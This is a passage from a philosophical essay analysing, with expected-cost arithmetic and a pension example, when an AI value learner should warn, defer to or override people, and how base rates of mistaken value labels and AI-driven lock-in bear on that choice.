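It could also warn her, by showing her what her income would be at 75 and how other early retirees have fared. Suppose the lost time and irritation from a warning amount to 1 unit of harm, and that warnings prevent half of real mistakes and put people off a sound choice 5% of the time.

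| Action | Cost if retiring is a mistake (68% likely) | Cost if retiring is sound (32% likely) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 20 | 0 | 13.6 |
| Override her | 0 | 80 | 25.6 |
| Warn her | 11 | 5 | 9.1 |

Warning her is clearly best, and with these costs it is best whenever *q* is between about 13% and 64%. The simple threshold of 20% therefore leads to overriding too often, because it leaves out warning, which is often better. If the label against early retirement had belonged to the well-supported group, *q* would have been about 16%. Under the simple rule, the system would then have overridden her at an expected cost of 13, compared with 10 for a warning.

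Her response to the warning is evidence too. On the same assumptions, 95% of people with good reasons to retire would go ahead after the warning, and so would half of those making a mistake. If she still wants to retire, the chance that the label is wrong about her rises from 32% to 47%.

A warning also helps with a question that de Font-Reaulx (2025) leaves open in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. Someone smokes because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and would otherwise stop. Should a machine serve the wish he has or the one he would have if he knew the facts? Telling him the facts lets him decide for himself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar limit on AI systems, which should not worsen the factual errors behind people's preferences and may help correct them where the evidence is reliable. The proposal doesn't extend to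 moral disagreements, so it would let a system tell the pensioner what income to expect but not that idleness is shameful.

Overriding is easier to justify when the behaviour endangers other people. If a drunk man tries to start his car, *C*1 includes the deaths he might cause, while *C*2 may be little more than a taxi fare. If *C*1 is 99 times *C*2, preventing the car from starting is better than letting him drive unless the label is at least 99% likely to be wrong. A warning would be a poor substitute because he is too drunk to weigh it.

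### Whether past rates apply to present labels

One objection is that today's labels may differ from those in any historical register. They may rest on better evidence or concern less obvious dangers. A value learner may also collect them from people paid to rate an AI system's answers, whereas the register comes from printed advice.

Such ratings may not be settled judgments. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and answer differently when asked again. They found that this inconsistency pushed the results in a particular direction in two sets of ratings used in AI research. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

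Ratings also depend on what people believe about the actor's abilities. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver but may be fatal for a clumsy one. In their experiment, changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Likewise, someone who calls mountaineering a mistake may be picturing a novice, and may be wrong about an experienced climber.

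These are good reasons to adjust a historical rate and widen the range around it, but a rate is still needed because a machine has to act anyway, and its actions imply one. With the costs above, a system that overrides the pensioner acts as if the label had less than a 13% chance of being wrong about her. It is better to state that figure and compare it with the record.

Researchers can also test how well the rate from one period predicts the rate in the next, for example by comparing the share of labels from 1900 to 1930 that were overturned within 50 years with the share for labels from 1930 to 1960. If the rate varies widely between periods, it is a poor guide to the future. Projecting a trend is risky too. *ProgressGym* tested ways for AI systems to anticipate changes in human values, and extending the latest change in a straight line did not give the best result on any task, though the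 paper calls its findings exploratory.

### When a label has its own evidence

Consulting the average is pointless when the evidence about a particular label is as strong as it is for smoking. If 14% of labels are wrong, the starting odds are about 6 to 1 that a label is right. Evidence that is 1,000 times more likely to appear if the label is right than if it is wrong raises those odds to about 6,000 to 1. Starting from even odds would give 1,000 to 1, and no sensible decision about cigarettes depends on the difference.

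Most labels have much weaker support. Suppose the evidence is only twice as likely to appear if the label is right as if it is wrong. Starting from the 14% rate, the odds that the label is right are 12 to 1, so it has an 8% chance of being wrong. Starting from even odds, that chance is 33%. In the pension example, 8% would justify overriding the person, while 33% would justify only a warning. The base rate therefore matters most for labels with little evidence behind them, which a machine is also most likely to get wrong.

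The same evidence can be counted twice. If a label is in the well-supported group because someone compared early retirees with other people, the 7% rate already partly reflects that comparison. The comparison should raise the odds further only to the extent that it is stronger than the usual evidence in that group.

People are also not very good at weighing the details of a case. Nixon and colleagues discuss a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated how likely patients were to be ill, both before and after seeing test results. Manski and Sheshinski review older research in which simple statistical formulas predicted better than clinicians, even when the clinicians had extra information about the patient. They caution that patients would not necessarily be better off if doctors always followed the formula, because a good decision also depends on what the patient wants.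 But these findings suggest that replacing the base rate with a close look at the case would often make predictions worse.

### Deference that hides its own errors

The objection that worries me most is that a machine may help preserve the labels it defers to. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. Each person in a group makes noisy observations of some quantity and tells an AI system what they believe. The system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. Because the result already includes their own belief, they count that belief twice, then pass it back to the system with more confidence.

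The outcome depends on the number of people (*n*), the weight the AI system gives each person's belief (λ1), and the weight each person gives the system's belief (λ2). If *n* × λ1 × λ2 is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value. With 100 people, this happens even if both weights are only slightly above 0.1.

The model leaves out fact-checking and everything an AI system can learn without asking people, so it doesn't show that real societies will get stuck. The evidence from real ChatGPT conversations is suggestive but fairly weak. Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of ideas in users' messages fell after some new versions came out, although in some cases it rose over time.

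The loop would also distort the observed rate at which mistake labels turn out to be wrong. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and critics expose half of those, so researchers observe a rate of 10%. If machines then defer to the labels and discourage the critics, only a quarter of the errors may be exposed. The observed rate falls to 5%, and a machine that updates on it will defer even more, although the labels are no better than before. Training may add to the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluators who train an AI system make errors in a pattern it can learn, a sufficiently capable system is guaranteed to generalise in undesirable ways.

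The best protection is to calculate the rate from records that the machine could not have influenced, such as "mistake" labels that people confirmed or overturned before AI advice was common. Opinions that people formed after consulting the machine should count for little or nothing as new evidence. Warning people instead of overriding them also helps, because some will ignore the warning and others can see how they fare. If every pension system refused early retirement, there would soon be no early retirees to study, and nobody could find out whether the label was wrong.

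### A number or a range

The calculation includes so many guesses that a single figure such as 32% looks more precise than it is. A range would reflect the uncertainty better, and it may be enough for a machine. Manski and Sheshinski point out that an inaccurate probability doesn't harm a decision if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true one.

Suppose we know only that the general claim against early retirement has between a 0% and a 40% chance of being wrong, the range for the whole register. Allowing for exceptions as before, the chance that it is wrong about the pensioner is between 10% and 46%. Warning her is the best action over nearly all of that range. At worst, when the true figure is 10%, the loss from warning her is 2.4 units greater than the loss from overriding her. Leaving her alone could lose 10 units more than the best action, and overriding her could lose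 almost 29 more. A cautious machine would therefore warn her, and it wouldn't need a more exact probability to decide.

The costs need ranges too, and they may be harder to pin down than the rate. Manski and Sheshinski show how little a planner can infer about people's ability to choose for themselves. If early retirement would turn out well for 50% of people and working on for 60%, then between 10% and 100% might do well if left to decide, depending on how well they pick the option that suits them. In the pension example, if the cost of wrongly keeping her at work were 20 units instead of 80, overriding her would be slightly better than warning her, even with a 32% chance that the label is wrong. A better historical register could not establish whether 20 or 80 is the right figure.
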